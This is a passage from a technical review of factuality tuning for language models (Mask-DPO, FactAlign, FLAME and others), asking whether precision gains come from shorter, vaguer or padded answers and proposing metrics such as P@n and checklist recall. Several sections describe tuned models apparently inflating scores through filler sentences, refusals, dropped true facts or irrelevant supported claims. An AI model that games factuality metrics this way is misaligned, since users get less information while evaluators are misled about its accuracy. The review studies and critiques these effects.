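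The mask removes the direct penalty on extra true facts but doesn't reward them, and it may leave the incentive to stop. Gu and colleagues define the mask over sentences without specifying how it treats the stop token. If that token counts as part of the last sentence, the loss still raises the probability of stopping after "She won two Nobel Prizes", because that sentence is correct. This lowers the probability of the sentence about Irène, since "Her" competes with the stop token for the same position. If the mask excludes the stop token, the loss no longer directly encourages stopping. However, the model can still avoid the false sentence about Geneva as easily by ending the answer before it as by writing something true in its place.

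The ranking is also a problem because it still uses a ratio, and taking the best and worst of 32 answers favours small counts at least as much as taking them from ten. ANAH-v2 has a label for sentences that contain no facts, and Gu and colleagues count those sentences as correct. A sentence such as "I hope this helps" therefore raises an answer's score, and the masked loss then trains the model to write it.

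Their results depend on whether they count sentences or claims. The table first gives correct and incorrect sentences across 177 test questions. It then gives supported and unsupported claims per answer, as scored by FActScore, for the same questions and for 183 biographies. All the training questions came from the same dataset as the 177 test questions but covered different topics.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sentences, correct / incorrect | Claims per answer, supported / unsupported | Claims per biography, supported / unsupported |
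|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 / 476 | 5.95 / 21.29 | 16.83 / 31.57 |
| DPO without the mask | 447 / 206 | 5.71 / 18.98 | not reported |
| Mask-DPO | 548 / 161 | 5.90 / 18.59 | 12.16 / 15.24 |

When answers are scored by sentence, Mask-DPO appears to do what factuality tuning should, with correct sentences rising by 19 percent and incorrect ones falling by two thirds. But when FActScore checks answers to the same questions, the number of supported claims barely changes, and unsupported claims fall by only 13 percent. The two checkers differ in several ways, but sentences that state no facts could account for part of the gap.

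One pair of answers in Gu and colleagues' paper fits that explanation. When asked what a hei-tiki is, the untuned model gave an answer that included two details about this Māori pendant: it is carved from greenstone, a type of jade, and women traditionally wore it. The tuned model's answer left out both details. It mentioned Māori cultural heritage three times, described the pendant's exact purpose as not well documented, and ended with a line expressing hope that the answer had helped. The tuned answer contained fewer hallucinations, but a single example can't show how common this change is.

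On biographies, the model became more accurate by writing less. Supported claims fell by 28 percent and unsupported ones by 52 percent. The cuts were selective, with a net loss of about 3.5 unsupported claims for every supported one, compared with a ratio of 1.9 to one in the original answers. FactTune, the method of Tian and colleagues, kept 15.93 supported claims per biography when Gu and colleagues applied it to the same model, and its score was only 1.4 points lower. There is no biography result for unmasked DPO, so the drop in claims can't be attributed to either the mask or the ranking.

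The mask's apparent advantage in correct sentences, 548 against 447, also needs caution, because chance differences in training data can change the count by as much. When Gu and colleagues trained models with Mask-DPO on two randomly selected groups of topics, one model produced 566 correct sentences and the other 454, while the ratio hardly changed (70.6 and 71.1 percent).

Choosing settings by the ratio can also favor one that produces fewer correct sentences. When Gu and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, 0.75 produced 733 correct sentences and a ratio of 76.0 percent, while their default of 0.8 produced 548 and a ratio of 77.5 percent. The default's ratio was 1.5 percentage points higher, but it produced a quarter fewer correct sentences.

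Gu and colleagues argue that the training changes what the model knows and not just how it writes. When they sampled 256 answers to each question and kept the best, the tuned model still scored 94 percent and the untuned one 81 percent. But they again judged the best answer by its share of correct sentences. A model that had learned to write safer, emptier sentences would also keep its lead, so the test can't separate better knowledge from a change in style.

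### FactAlign also rewards true sentences in weak responses

Mask-DPO trains only on the correct sentences of chosen responses, so it gets no training signal from the sentence about Irène. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) avoids this by building on Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each response instead of pairs. KTO raises the log-ratio of good responses above a reference point and pushes that of bad responses below it. The reference point is based on how far the model as a whole has drifted.

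Huang and Chen apply this to whole responses and to single sentences. For a response of n sentences, the sentence-level loss, fKTO, is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{fKTO}}(x,y)=\lambda_f-\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_n}{n}$$

Training averages this loss over the responses in a batch. Each v_i is the value of sentence i, given the prompt and the earlier sentences. It grows when a good sentence becomes more likely or a bad one less likely, and λ_f is a constant weight. A sentence is good only if the evidence supports all its claims. Dividing by n keeps a long response from carrying more weight than a short one. For the Curie pair, the sentence-level methods compare with DPO as follows:

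| Part of the pair | DPO | Mask-DPO | fKTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared true sentences | Cancel | Raised | Raised |
| Stopping after them | Raised | Raised if the stop token belongs to the last sentence | Raised on the same condition |
| True sentence about Irène | Lowered | No direct effect | Raised |
| False sentence about Geneva | Lowered | Lowered | Lowered |

The response-level label also works against brevity. Huang and Chen call a response good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. F1@100 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by 100, capped at 1. (Their printed formula counts all claims in the recall term, but their reported scores fit a count of only the supported ones.) Even an error-free answer needs more than 60 supported claims to pass, so the two-sentence Curie answer would fail.

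After three rounds of training, each on fresh samples, Gemma-2B went from 67 to 135 claims per response, and its precision rose from 77.4 to 79.6 percent. Llama-3-8B went from 122 to 133 claims, and its precision rose from 71.9 to 78.5 percent. The test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, which suits a method that rewards quantity.

Removing one component at a time suggests what each contributes. After one round, the full method gave Gemma a precision of 78.4 percent and an F1@100 of 77.1. Without fKTO, the sentence-level loss, these fell to 73.3 and 73.1. The untuned model had a higher precision than this, 77.4 percent, but a much lower F1@100, 61.7. Apparently the response-level label and the other training data made the model give more information but less accurately, and the sentence-level loss restored the accuracy.

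Some of the extra claims came from UltraFeedback, a general set of preferences over model answers that Huang and Chen mixed in. Training on that set alone raised F1@100 to 68.9 while precision fell to 69.9 percent, which implies roughly 68 supported claims per response, up from about 51. Huang and Chen note that general preference data tends to favour long answers. Part of FactAlign's result may therefore come from one length bias offsetting another.

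Amatya and colleagues compared the released Llama checkpoint with its base model on 190 prompts, scoring both in the same session. The number of claims per response hardly changed, from 46.0 for the base model to 45.2 for the tuned one. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4, and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0. The gain is much smaller than the one Huang and Chen reported, but it can't come from saying less, because the tuned model made more supported claims and about as many claims overall.

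They had less success when they retrained the method themselves. On Gemma-2B, without the general preference data, F1@100 fell from 42.8 to 40.1. Average length dropped from 705 to 593 words, but claim density rose from 7.7 to 10.0 per hundred words, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. A correction based on token counts would have treated that model as too brief, even though its answers contained more claims than before. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with LoRA adapters and a smaller training budget, FactAlign did not significantly change precision, and supported claims on general factual prompts fell from 19.9 to 18.1 per response.

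## Which measurements show that precision rose because the answer shrank?

Precision can rise because a model makes fewer errors, or because it drops true claims along with less reliable ones. Precision alone can't distinguish these cases, but the counts of supported claims (F) and unsupported claims (T − F) can. If T − F falls while F holds steady, the model has become more accurate and still gives as much information. If F falls too, the model has also dropped some true claims. In the running example, moving from answer B to answer A would lower both counts.

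*FLAME* reports both counts for Llama-2 70B before and after DPO on factuality pairs alone. Alpaca Fact has 241 prompts and FAVA has 141, all of which call for factual answers. The fifth column is the average F divided by the average T.

| Prompts | Average precision (%) | F | Unsupported | Average F / average T (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7 → 47.1 | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 | 44.1 → 45.3 | 1221 → 1166 |
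| Alpaca Fact | 38.6 → 48.2 | 16.7 → 17.5 | 29.0 → 19.0 | 36.5 → 47.9 | 969 → 1192 |
| FAVA | 54.4 → 57.9 | 21.2 → 20.0 | 25.8 → 15.9 | 45.1 → 55.7 | 912 → 1104 |

On biographies, the model made 1.3 fewer supported claims and 2.9 fewer unsupported claims per answer. On Alpaca Fact, errors fell by a third and F rose slightly, which is the intended result of factuality tuning. The FAVA answers grew 21 percent longer but their claim count fell from 47.0 to 35.9, so length alone would wrongly suggest that the model was making more claims.

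The two versions of precision in the table also disagree. FActScore computes each answer's precision and then averages, so an answer with four claims counts as much as one with forty. Dividing the average counts gives every claim equal weight. The two are related as follows:

$$\frac{\bar F}{\bar T}=\bar P+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(P,T)}{\bar T}$$

Bars denote averages over prompts, and P is an answer's precision. The covariance is negative when answers with fewer claims tend to be more precise. On biographies, it was slightly negative before training and more negative afterwards. Average precision rose by 2.4 points, but nearly half of that gain disappears when every claim has equal weight. On FAVA, the average understates the change, rising by 3.5 points while precision calculated from the total claim counts rose by 10.6.

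Counts per answer leave out the prompts that a model declines. In the biographies that Min and colleagues had people check, ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 42.5 percent. But FActScore ignores declined prompts, and ChatGPT declined 14.2 percent of the prompts, compared with 0.5 percent for InstructGPT. If a refusal counts as zero, the scores become 50.0 and 42.3, and ChatGPT's lead shrinks from 15.8 points to 7.7. Zero is a harsh score for an honest refusal, but a tuned model could raise its precision by refusing the hard prompts, and F and T per answer would not show those refusals.

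### FActScore's penalty and the win rate

According to its documentation (Min, 2023), FActScore's code partly guards against very short answers by lowering the score when an answer has fewer than γ facts. The default γ is 10, or about two sentences. Answer A has exactly 10 claims, so it keeps its full 0.90 and still beats B.

The threshold is far below the number of facts models normally write. GPT-4's biographies averaged 60.8 facts in Min's results, so a model could drop five sixths of them without a penalty. In the same results, Alpaca 7B scored slightly higher than Vicuna 7B, at 39.7 percent versus 38.9, although its biographies averaged 17.4 facts and Vicuna's averaged 45.6. That works out to roughly 7 supported facts per biography for Alpaca and 18 for Vicuna.

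*FLAME* reports scores with γ set to 0, which turns the penalty off. It assumes that Alpaca Eval, a separate test of instruction following, already accounts for insufficient detail. Alpaca Eval measures win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to a baseline's. The results give some reason to doubt the assumption. Against a fixed baseline, DPO on factuality pairs raised the win rate from 27.1 to 40.8 percent, while supported claims per biography fell. The win rate came from 805 general instructions and the claim counts from 183 biography prompts, so lost detail in the biographies could not affect the win rate.

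Win rate and F, the number of supported claims, can move in opposite directions on the same prompts. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most precise samples, then trained it with DPO. Fine-tuning cut average F across six benchmarks from 23.5 to 17.5, yet the model still won 51.0 percent of comparisons with the original. DPO then raised F to 25.7, but the win rate fell to 37.8 percent. GPT-4o judged the answers on how well they followed the instruction, and the loss of a quarter of the supported claims apparently affected its verdicts less than whatever DPO changed. A low win rate suggests that something went wrong, but a win rate near 50 percent doesn't rule out shrinkage.

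### F1@K depends on the choice of K

F1@K combines precision with a measure of quantity. Song and colleagues took it from Wei and colleagues' *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), and FactAlign's F1@100 is the same measure with K set to 100. K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall:

$$P=\frac{F}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{F}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

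The score is zero if F is zero. As long as F is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to 2F/(T + K). Song and colleagues set K separately for each dataset, as the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models they tested. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, used twice their value on LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers. Answers A and B score as follows:

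| K | Where the value comes from | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Illustration | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 11 | Song and colleagues, user conversations with ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 20 | Illustration | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 26 | Song and colleagues, biographies | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 32 | Song and colleagues, LongFact | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 64 | Li and colleagues, LongFact | 0.24 | 0.36 |

A scores higher when K is below 11, B scores higher when K is above 11, and they tie at 11. Scores computed with different values of K aren't comparable, even on the same prompts.

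A median also depends on which models are in the comparison. Song and colleagues acknowledge that short, to-the-point answers score lower when other models add auxiliary information. A worse problem would arise if a developer recomputed K from the tuned model's own answers. With K fixed at 20, a model that moved from B to A would see its score fall from 0.75 to 0.60. If K dropped to 10 along with the model's claim count, the same change would raise the score from 0.75 to 0.90.

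F1@K also changes which claims are worth making. While F is below K, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported exceeds F/(T + K), which is half the current F1@K. For answer A at K = 20, that threshold is 0.30, compared with 0.90 under plain precision. Adding claims that are more likely to be false than true can therefore raise A's expected score. Once F exceeds K, only precision affects the score, so an answer with 60 supported claims could be cut to K of them without losing recall.

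These measures can give sharply conflicting results for the same model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, with reinforcement learning. In one run, the factuality reward was the average estimated truthfulness of an answer's claims, so, like precision, it didn't depend on the number of claims. A separate term discouraged very long answers. FActScore on biographies rose from 46.8 to 69.6 percent, the highest of any reward setting they compared. On LongWiki, another long-answer benchmark, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall at K = 32 fell from 0.661 to 0.369 and F1@32 fell from 0.511 to 0.422. On LongFact, F1@64 rose from 0.637 to 0.685 and recall barely changed, but GPT-4.1 chose the tuned model's answer only 36.8 percent of the time.

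### Raw F counts irrelevant facts too

Chen and colleagues drop K and report F alone. They argue that a dataset's median is a poor estimate of how many claims an answer should contain. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but Song and colleagues' formula caps it at 1. Their objection to the median holds, and F also records losses above K.

F counts every supported claim, including trivial and off-topic ones, and some of the models that Chen and colleagues trained learned to raise F by adding such claims. In the human version of FActScore, annotators could label a fact irrelevant, which lowered the score because irrelevant facts stayed in the denominator. About 15 percent of the labels for PerplexityAI, a search-based system, were "irrelevant", often because it had copied search results with little connection to the person it was describing. The automatic version labels each fact only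 as true or false.

F also depends on how finely the extractor divides the text. In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE's extractor produced four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, about twice as many as VeriScore extracts per sentence from model-written biographies. A drop in F between two papers may therefore be due to a change of extractor.

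### Recall against a list of facts

Comparing an answer with a list of facts it should contain would identify irrelevant claims, because they would match nothing on the list, and would also reveal important omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

Li and colleagues built partial lists of this kind from the model's own answers. The base model answered each question eight times at a high sampling temperature. Software extracted the claims, retrieved ten documents for each from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and had a verifier label the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Li and colleagues kept the supported claims, then removed duplicates and claims of low importance. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced about 38 supported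 claims per question to a checklist of about 11.

To score a new answer, a model marks each item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Recall is the consistent share:

$$R_{\text{list}}=\frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}}+N_{\text{contradictory}}+N_{\text{missing}}}$$

B would score at least as well as A on any such list, because B makes every claim that A makes.

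This kind of list suits measuring shrinkage because it contains only facts the model could state before tuning. If recall falls, the tuned model has stopped stating some of them. But the list omits anything the model failed to mention in eight attempts, and the importance filter involves judgement about what belongs in a good answer. Li and colleagues used their checklists as a training reward and evaluated the models with recall at K. A developer who wanted to evaluate with checklists would need a separate set of questions, since a model trained on a checklist has learned to cover it.

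### Precision at an equal number of claims

A fall in F shows that the model gives less information, but not how much of the precision gain came from that. One way to find out is to compare both models at the same number of claims. Later claims tend to be less accurate, so comparing a short answer with a long one means comparing an opening with an opening plus a weaker ending. A fairer comparison scores only the first n claims of each:

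$$P@n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j$$

Here s_j is 1 if the j-th claim is supported and 0 otherwise. If B's first ten claims are the ten it shares with A, both answers score 0.90 at n = 10. The whole 15-point difference in precision then comes from the claims B makes after A stops.

The comparison has to leave out prompts on which either answer has fewer than n claims, and the model's answers may have shrunk most on these prompts. A small n keeps more of them but tests only the easiest claims. Answers should also be matched prompt by prompt, because a pool of long answers and a pool of short ones may differ mainly in their subjects, which can affect precision. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure.

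Matching on word count is a weaker control, because the padded version of A has as many words as B but only half as many claims. Another option is to ask both models for answers of the same length, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This would also test whether the tuned model can still supply facts it no longer includes by default. Neither method detects a switch to vaguer claims.

### The numbers a paper needs to report

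For the training pairs, a paper should give the average length and average T of the chosen and rejected responses.

A paper should report at least the response rate, average F and average T for the model before and after tuning, using the same prompts, extractor and checker. If F or the response rate falls, some of the precision gain may have come from saying less, and P@n helps to estimate how much. If F rises instead, the paper also needs checklist recall or a win rate on the same prompts, because the extra claims may be true but irrelevant.

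## Do models tuned on these pairs say less?

Some models say less after tuning, but not all. In published tests of offline training, where the pairs stay fixed while the model learns, the change in supported claims per biography ranged from a 28 percent fall to a 43 percent rise. Unsupported claims fell in nearly every test. The tests all used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Two scorers, opposite results on biographies

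The cleanest comparison comes from Tian and colleagues, who ranked the same sampled answers in three ways and trained a separate model on each ranking. One ranking used FActScore's check against Wikipedia, and the other two used the model's own maximum and expected confidence. The table gives the average number of claims per answer about 125 people and 100 medical conditions held out from training. "Before DPO" refers to the model after supervised fine-tuning on all the sampled answers.

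| Model and ranking | Biographies, supported / unsupported | Precision (%) | Medical answers, supported / unsupported | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B before DPO | 13.5 / 6.5 | 69.6 | 10.0 / 6.9 | 60.0 |
| Wikipedia check | 14.5 / 3.7 | 81.2 | 12.6 / 4.2 | 74.6 |
| Maximum confidence | 9.7 / 2.4 | 81.9 | 11.5 / 5.6 | 66.8 |
| Expected confidence | 10.8 / 3.3 | 79.0 | 11.5 / 6.6 | 64.1 |
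| Llama-2 7B before DPO | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7 | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7 |
| Wikipedia check | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0 | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9 |
| Maximum confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 78.3 | 12.9 / 5.3 | 70.6 |
| Expected confidence | 12.7 / 3.7 | 79.7 | 12.8 / 5.2 | 71.0 |

Both models made more supported claims per biography after tuning on the Wikipedia-checked pairs. Llama-2 gained almost six supported claims and lost almost four unsupported ones, so its total rose from 20.0 to 22.1. Llama-1 gained one supported claim, but its total fell from 20.1 to 18.3 because it made fewer unsupported claims.

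The confidence-ranked pairs had the opposite effect on biographies. With maximum confidence, Llama-1 went from 20.1 claims to 12.2, and its supported claims fell by 28 percent. Its precision was still slightly higher than with the Wikipedia check (81.9 percent against 81.2), so choosing by precision would favor the confidence-tuned model even though it makes a third fewer true claims than the other.

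The two scorers reward different things, which may explain this. If a sampled biography correctly names an obscure film, the Wikipedia check counts the claim as a success, but the confidence scorer gives it a low score when the model's repeated answers disagree. Ranking by confidence therefore discourages low-confidence claims, including correct ones.

On medical questions, however, every ranking increased supported claims and reduced unsupported ones. This may be partly because of how GPT-3.5 turned claims into questions. In the examples it had to follow, a claim about a symptom of breast cancer becomes a yes-or-no question about whether the symptoms include it. A model may well answer yes almost every time, so its confidence would separate safe claims from risky ones less sharply than it does for dates and film titles. Tian and colleagues tested neither explanation. They also counted a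 medical claim as correct only if GPT-3.5 judged it relevant to the question, so some of the increase could come from more relevant answers.

A cruder confidence scorer resampled the named entities in an answer instead of whole claims. Tuning with it raised precision less than tuning with the full version, but also lost fewer true claims. With maximum confidence, the tuned Llama-1 produced 12.2 supported and 4.7 unsupported claims per biography, with a precision of 74.2 percent.

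Human evaluators confirmed that accuracy had risen for Llama-1 with the Wikipedia check. On a subset of 25 answers per model, they rated biographies 58 percent accurate before DPO and 85 percent after, a gain about as large as FActScore's. On medical answers, they found a rise from 66 to 84 percent, while the FActScore figure rose from 53 to 81. The evaluators counted both the total facts and the false facts in each answer, but the paper gives only the ratio, so their results support the precision figures but don't show whether the answers became less detailed.

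### The same recipe on other starting models

*FLAME* includes a pilot study that repeats the Wikipedia-checked recipe on Llama-2 7B, using ten biographies for each of 495 people as training data. DPO raised supported claims from 13.4 to 15.4 per biography and lowered unsupported ones from 21.8 to 20.7. Both changes are in the same direction as in Tian and colleagues' Llama-2 result, but precision rose by only 3.7 points, compared with their 19.3.

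The choice of people probably accounts for much of that gap. The 183 test subjects in *FLAME* range from famous to obscure, while Tian and colleagues chose well-known people, about whom a small model can state more true facts. *FLAME* also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1.0. Lower temperatures make the ten answers more alike, which leaves smaller differences to rank them by.

Tian and colleagues also applied their method to Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. Before this tuning, the model made 21.4 supported and 6.3 unsupported claims per biography. Tuning on the Wikipedia-checked pairs lowered these to 20.0 and 4.4, and tuning on the two confidence rankings lowered supported claims to 19.1 and 18.8. The totals fell by 12 to 14 percent, though Tian and colleagues describe this as no significant decrease in the total number of facts. On medical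 questions, tuning on each of the three rankings increased the chat model's supported claims.

Small changes like these may not be reliable. In an earlier draft of Tian and colleagues' paper, with 59 test subjects, the chat model's supported claims rose from 19.0 to 19.9 with the Wikipedia check and to 20.9 with maximum confidence. In the published version, supported claims fell with both methods. A shift of one or two claims per biography is apparently within the variation between two rounds of the same study. The large gain for Llama-2 without chat training appeared in both versions, with supported claims rising from 12.2 to 17.1 in the draft and from 13.5 to 19.3 in the published one.

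The chat model also lets us test whether brevity carries over from one task to another, as the DPO loss suggests it could. Tian and colleagues trained it on biography pairs and tested it on medical questions, then did the reverse. After biography training, supported claims per medical answer rose from 9.6 to 11.6, while unsupported ones stayed at 6.7. After medical training, supported claims per biography fell from 21.4 to 21.1 and unsupported ones from 6.3 to 5.5. If the biography pairs had mainly taught the model to stop early, its medical answers should have shrunk, but they grew. The differences are small, so this is only weak evidence against a general habit of stopping early.

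### Plainer sentences and vaguer details

Tian and colleagues don't report response lengths, saying only that the model gives "somewhat terser responses" after factuality tuning. Their earlier draft says the tuned model writes simpler, more direct sentences, with fewer casual phrases and less storytelling, and sometimes gives biographical facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the model trained on Wikipedia-checked pairs as less conversational than the model it was tuned from on 77.5 percent of 40 Llama-1 answers and 65.6 percent of 32 Llama-2 answers.

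In the published version, GPT-4 compared 100 samples for fluency. It preferred the Wikipedia-checked model, which had gained true claims in biographies, to its starting point in only 33 percent of cases. For the two confidence-ranked models, which had lost true claims there, the figures were 75 and 80 percent.

One printed example suggests that a terser answer can also be vaguer. Before DPO, Llama-1's biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig is 87 words long and gives dates and places for the start of her career, including a spell at the San Francisco Art Institute in 2002. After DPO on Wikipedia-checked pairs, the biography is 69 words long. It replaces the dated details with the statement that she "started acting at a young age" and names *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice. It adds her year of birth, but also claims an Oscar nomination for acting in *Lady Bird*, a film she directed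 and did not appear in.

A vague claim like "at a young age" counts as much as a specific one. Tian and colleagues checked whether claims were relevant but not how specific they were, so some of the added supported claims may carry little information, though a single biography isn't enough to tell how many.

### Longer answers with fewer claims

The Llama-2 70B experiment in *FLAME* started with a model trained on human-written answers to general instructions. The DPO stage used 3,315 factuality pairs, each made from the best and worst of four sampled answers.

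The paper doesn't state the unit for its average lengths, but it is almost certainly characters. The average biography had a length of 1,221 before DPO, and the sample biographies printed in *FLAME* are very roughly 100 to 200 words long, which is about how many words fit in 1,221 characters. If the unit were words, the model would have made only one claim every 25 words, which is far too few for an extractor like FActScore's that finds several facts in a typical sentence of a biography.

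With lengths in characters, claim density follows from the supported and unsupported counts:

| Prompts | Length | Claims (T) | Claims per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1221 → 1166 (−5%) | 47.9 → 43.7 (−9%) | 39 → 37 |
| Alpaca Fact | 969 → 1192 (+23%) | 45.7 → 36.5 (−20%) | 47 → 31 |
| FAVA | 912 → 1104 (+21%) | 47.0 → 35.9 (−24%) | 52 → 33 |

On biographies, the model wrote slightly shorter text with slightly fewer claims, so claim density hardly changed. On the other two sets, density fell by more than a third because the text grew while the number of claims shrank. Most of the missing claims were unsupported, so whether the model says less there depends on the measure. It writes more text and makes fewer claims, but about as many true ones.

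*FLAME* doesn't print this model's answers, so it's unclear what the extra text contains, but the starting model's answer to one Alpaca prompt offers a clue. Asked which famous actors began on Broadway, it produced a bare numbered list that passed 50 entries before hitting the length limit, repeating John Cusack, John Turturro and a few others many times. A list like that packs many claims into few characters. If DPO replaced some lists with ordinary sentences, the text would get longer while the number of claims fell, and losing the repeated names would not hurt readers.

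A further experiment in *FLAME* shows what happens as the share of factuality training grows. Here the factuality pairs were mixed with pairs ranked by how well the answer followed the instruction:

| Training pairs for Llama-2 70B | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following pairs only | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Plus factuality pairs for prompts that call for facts | 23.7 | 30.3 |
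| Plus factuality pairs for all prompts | 21.7 | 25.3 |

Each step lowered the number of both supported and unsupported claims. The first step removed about five unsupported claims for every supported one lost, and the second removed only about two and a half. The trade between accuracy and detail seems to get worse with each step, although two steps are little evidence of a trend.

### A baseline that hardly moved

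Li and colleagues provide a test on a newer model, a version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They trained it using DPO with FActScore as the reward, as a baseline for their own method.

| Benchmark | Recall at K | Precision | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWiki (K = 32) | 0.503 → 0.502 | 0.532 → 0.538 | 0.494 → 0.496 |
| LongFact (K = 64) | 0.403 → 0.407 | 0.760 → 0.765 | 0.507 → 0.512 |
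| Factory (K = 64) | 0.138 → 0.158 | 0.286 → 0.308 | 0.175 → 0.190 |

None of the three benchmarks shows the model saying less. On LongWiki and LongFact, almost nothing changed. On Factory, a set of difficult, human-verified prompts, the figures correspond to a rise from roughly 9 to 10 supported claims per answer, and precision improved slightly.

The largest gain came on a fourth benchmark, biographies, where FActScore rose from 48.7 to 53.0 percent. Li and colleagues give recall for the other three benchmarks but not for this one, so their table doesn't show whether the biographies shrank. A judge slightly preferred the starting model's answers on LongFact and Factory, where the tuned model won 47.2 and 44.4 percent of comparisons. Lost detail can't easily explain this preference, because recall didn't fall on either benchmark.

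Li and colleagues' DPO baseline doesn't fit their claim that methods rewarded by FActScore consistently give up recall for precision. Online reinforcement learning with the same scorer and starting model fits it better, but only on LongWiki, where recall fell to 0.472 as precision rose to 0.647.

### What separates the cases

For biographies, at least, the choice of scorer affects how many supported claims a tuned model makes. Tian and colleagues used the same sampled answers and starting models with both scorers. In all four comparisons without chat training, models made fewer supported claims after tuning on the confidence rankings and more after tuning on the Wikipedia-checked ones. The medical results show that the scorer isn't the only factor.

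The starting model looks important too. The table collects the biography results for pairs ranked against Wikipedia:

| Model before DPO | What it had learned from | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B, Tian and colleagues | Sampled biographies | 13.5 → 14.5 (+7%) |
| Llama-2 7B, Tian and colleagues | Sampled biographies | 13.5 → 19.3 (+43%) |
| Llama-2 7B, *FLAME* | Sampled biographies | 13.4 → 15.4 (+15%) |
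| Llama-2 70B, *FLAME* | Human-written answers to general instructions | 21.1 → 19.8 (−6%) |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Tian and colleagues | Meta's chat training | 21.4 → 20.0 (−6%) |

The three models that had been trained only to imitate sampled biographies produced more true claims after preference tuning, and the two with general instruction training produced fewer. When Gu and colleagues applied the Tian method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also had instruction training, true claims also fell, by 5 percent. In Amatya and colleagues' 2026 reproduction of FLAME, DPO on the same model left the total number of claims almost unchanged.

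One possible explanation is that training a model to imitate raw samples makes it leave out facts it could have given. Tian and colleagues sampled the training answers from Llama-1, so Llama-2 first learned to write like a weaker model. The chat version of Llama-2, a model of the same size and family, can give over 21 supported claims per biography. DPO may have recovered some of this unused knowledge in the plain version, while the chat version had little left to recover. The chat model's medical answers fit this explanation, since they started with fewer supported claims than the plain model's and the number rose after DPO.

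This remains a guess, because the starting models also differ in size, answer length and prompts. The losses are about as small as the one whose sign changed between the two versions of the Tian paper. A direct test would prepare one base model in both ways and train both resulting models on the same pairs. The two Llama-2 runs of Tian and colleagues come close, but the chat model differs from the plain one in far more than its starting claim count.

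The type of prompt also matters. A single trained model in *FLAME* wrote shorter biographies but longer answers to general factual questions. Biographies may be easier to cut because a life story can stop after almost any sentence, while a question about symptoms or causes calls for particular facts. None of these studies tested this explanation. The subject's fame may also matter, and an average over all subjects would hide such a difference. In two examples from *FLAME*, the model trained with the full method gave a relatively short biography of a little-known actress and a detailed one of a popular actor.

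Evidence on the effect of pair selection is weaker still. Tian and colleagues used every pair, while the 70B experiment in *FLAME* used only the best and worst answers and dropped pairs whose answers differed widely in how well they followed the instruction. *FLAME* also compared best-against-worst selection with using all pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2, and precision on biographies was 44.9 and 45.0 percent, respectively. The comparison doesn't include counts of supported and unsupported claims, so the two rules could have produced quite different amounts of detail at nearly the same precision.

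The average claim counts of chosen and rejected responses may not predict the tuned model's claim count either. In the *FLAME* pilot, one set of pairs used biographies written with retrieved Wikipedia passages as the chosen responses and the model's unaided biographies as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the model's output from 37.2 claims to 47.6, even though the chosen kind of biography averaged slightly fewer claims on the test subjects (34.5) than the rejected kind (36.4). Supported claims fell from 13.5 to 12.7, and unsupported ones rose from 23.7 to 34.9. *FLAME* attributes this to training on facts the model didn't know, which may encourage it to make up others. In verification-ranked pairs, the model usually writes both responses itself, so this failure is less likely.

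## When is a shorter, vaguer or more hedged answer the right one?

Factuality tuning should remove some detail. If a model can't reliably give someone's correct birth date, a biography that omits the date, gives only the decade or marks it as uncertain is better than one with an invented date. The same change makes the answer worse if the model can reliably give the correct date. A drop in the number of claims is therefore a fault only when it removes details the model could reliably have gotten right.

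### Withholding what the model does not know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a fine-tuned model faces an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers it was trained on for other questions it didn't know. The model invents detail if those answers were detailed and responds cautiously if they were cautious.

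They tested this by training Llama-2 7B on short quiz questions. In one dataset, the unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as their answer. The resulting model still answered familiar questions and declined more often as the questions became less familiar. Another dataset had just as many "I don't know" answers but didn't reserve them for unfamiliar questions, and the model trained on it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at the same rate.

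If this carries over to preference pairs, pairs in which the shorter answer wins mainly on obscure subjects could teach a model to be brief about those subjects. If the shorter answer also wins on famous subjects, the pairs would not teach the model to treat the two differently. Kang and colleagues did not test DPO, so this is an extrapolation.

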